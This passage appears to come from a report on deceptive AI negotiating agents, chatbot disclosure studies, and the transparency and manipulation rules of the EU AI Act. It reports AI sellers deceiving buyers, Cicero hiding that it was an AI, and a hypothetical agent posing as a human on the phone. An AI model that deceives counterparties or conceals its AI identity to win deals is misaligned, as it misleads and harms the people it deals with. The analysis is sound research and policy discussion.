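|---|---|---|
| Buying every unit is worthwhile | Up by about 37 percentage points | Up by 19.4 points |
| Buying every unit loses money | Sales fall to zero | Down by 6.7 points |

Deception raised sales where a rational buyer would tolerate it, but by only 52% of the predicted amount, so buyers were more suspicious than the theory predicts. Where deception should have ended sales completely, it reduced them only slightly. Many buyers were not suspicious enough and kept paying for goods worth less than their price on average.

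Deception became less effective over repeated rounds. Buyers who faced the fully deceptive seller bought 78% of units in the first round but 46% in the sixth, when the rate for the honest seller was the same. Between the early and late rounds, purchases from the deceptive seller fell by 12.3 points more than purchases from the honest one. The static benchmark does not measure this loss of credibility.

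In some games, the researchers also varied the seller's wording. Sellers sold as much with a bare "yes" or "no" as with the standard message. They sold 4.4 points less with more rhetorical messages, though that difference could be due to chance. The advice mattered in these games, but more elaborate wording apparently didn't increase sales.

Galat and Rizoiu describe their opponents as "agents and humans" but don't say how many were human. The bargaining leaderboard alone listed 460 agents, so programs may have made most of the purchases. The results are therefore weak evidence about people, though they are good evidence about this pool of opponents. The researchers also warn that the results don't show that deception is desirable or safe outside the competition.

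### Why Cicero's opponents were not told

Bakhtin and colleagues said they didn't tell players which opponent was an AI because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person and expected players to treat it differently if they knew. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it. After the league ended, the researchers told all the participants about the AI and asked for their consent to publish conversations with Cicero.

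Concealing that Cicero was an AI made the league a fairer test of its skill, but less realistic for judging an agent that has to identify itself. Even Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, in which people expected bots but didn't know which players were bots, don't show how Cicero would perform if every message were labeled as coming from an AI.

### Two opposite effects of disclosure

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo and others, 2019) reports a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a person. When the chatbot didn't reveal what it was, it sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

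Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and ended the call sooner than customers who didn't know. They also considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although both groups talked to the same chatbot. These effects were smaller if the chatbot identified itself later in the call or if the customer had used AI before.

Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot has a larger effect in some settings than in others. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, had a chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers for a Chinese freight platform. Disclosure reduced the drivers' response rate by only about 11%. Drivers who want work may care less that the caller is a chatbot than customers who didn't ask for a sales call.

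*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which disclosure made an AI more persuasive rather than less. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant believed. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

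Tomaino attributes this to a belief that arguing with a machine is pointless. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many explained that its position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. So they made fewer counterarguments, which left them more open to the other side.

Other research has found similar results. Stanford Report (2025) covers a study in which people were more open to opposing political messages when they thought an AI had written them. In debates that Reason describes, participants who believed their opponent was an AI also moved further towards its position. The debates are weaker evidence, because the participants were guessing. Some may have decided that their opponent was an AI because it argued so well.

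The results of the sales calls and the conversations about exercise are compatible because in both cases people put less effort into talking to a machine. A customer who says little can hang up without buying anything, but a participant who has agreed to complete a conversation can't avoid the AI's arguments so easily, and resists them less by saying less. The stakes were also higher in the sales calls, because a purchase costs money and requires some trust in the seller. The technology also changed between the two studies. The 2019 chatbot made highly structured calls to customers who had less experience with AI than people do now.

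In a negotiation, people can walk away as well as argue. An agent that discloses it is an AI might therefore make fewer deals but get better terms in the ones it makes. To test this, researchers would need to keep the agent and its offers the same, randomly vary whether people know it is an AI, and measure both the number of deals and the prices.

### What EU law requires

*AI Deception* called in 2023 for laws that make AI systems identify themselves. The European Union now has such a law in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed other parts of the Act but left this date unchanged, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms.

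Article 50 requires providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, to design it so that people know they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explicitly include agents that negotiate or conclude contracts. According to the guidelines, a negotiating agent has to:

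- identify itself as an AI no later than the first interaction;
- say on whose behalf it is acting;
- identify itself again if someone asks what it is, or seems likely to be confused about it.

A notice hidden in the terms and conditions isn't enough to tell people they are dealing with an AI, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant". A company also can't wait until late in a sales call to reveal that the agent is a chatbot, even though waiting would protect its sales. Disclosure isn't required if it is obvious that the other party is an AI, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases where almost no doubt remains.

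The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. This matters most for the second item, because Article 50's basic duty is only to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

The rule also doesn't cover some negotiations. An employee who uses an AI to draft messages, reviews them properly and sends them doesn't have to disclose it. The rule also doesn't apply when two AI agents negotiate only with each other. Systems built and used solely for scientific research are exempt, so a secret experiment like Cicero's league could still be legal under the AI Act, although ethical standards for research would apply. A commercial agent that posed as a human, for example by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend, would be much harder to defend.

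Even an agent that identifies itself as an AI is subject to a separate ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes two prohibitions, one on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other on exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

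According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a company can break the Act's ban on manipulative techniques without intending to manipulate anyone. The definition of deception in *AI Deception* likewise doesn't depend on what the system intended. But the ban is much narrower because it requires significant harm. It would almost certainly not cover a false claim that a buyer can't pay more than $32 for a desk, but it might cover an agent that frightened people in financial trouble into ruinous repayments.

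The Commission also recognises "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as persuasion that is transparent and respects individual autonomy. Adapting an argument to the listener isn't prohibited in itself. The Commission says the same of personalised advertising, if it doesn't use manipulative techniques or exploit vulnerabilities.

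Ordinary consumer law prohibits some of the smaller lies. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans businesses from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, so a shop's agent can't describe a scratched desk as flawless, whether or not it has disclosed that it is an AI. The directive protects consumers from businesses, so it doesn't stop a consumer's agent from lying to the shop about the most it can pay.
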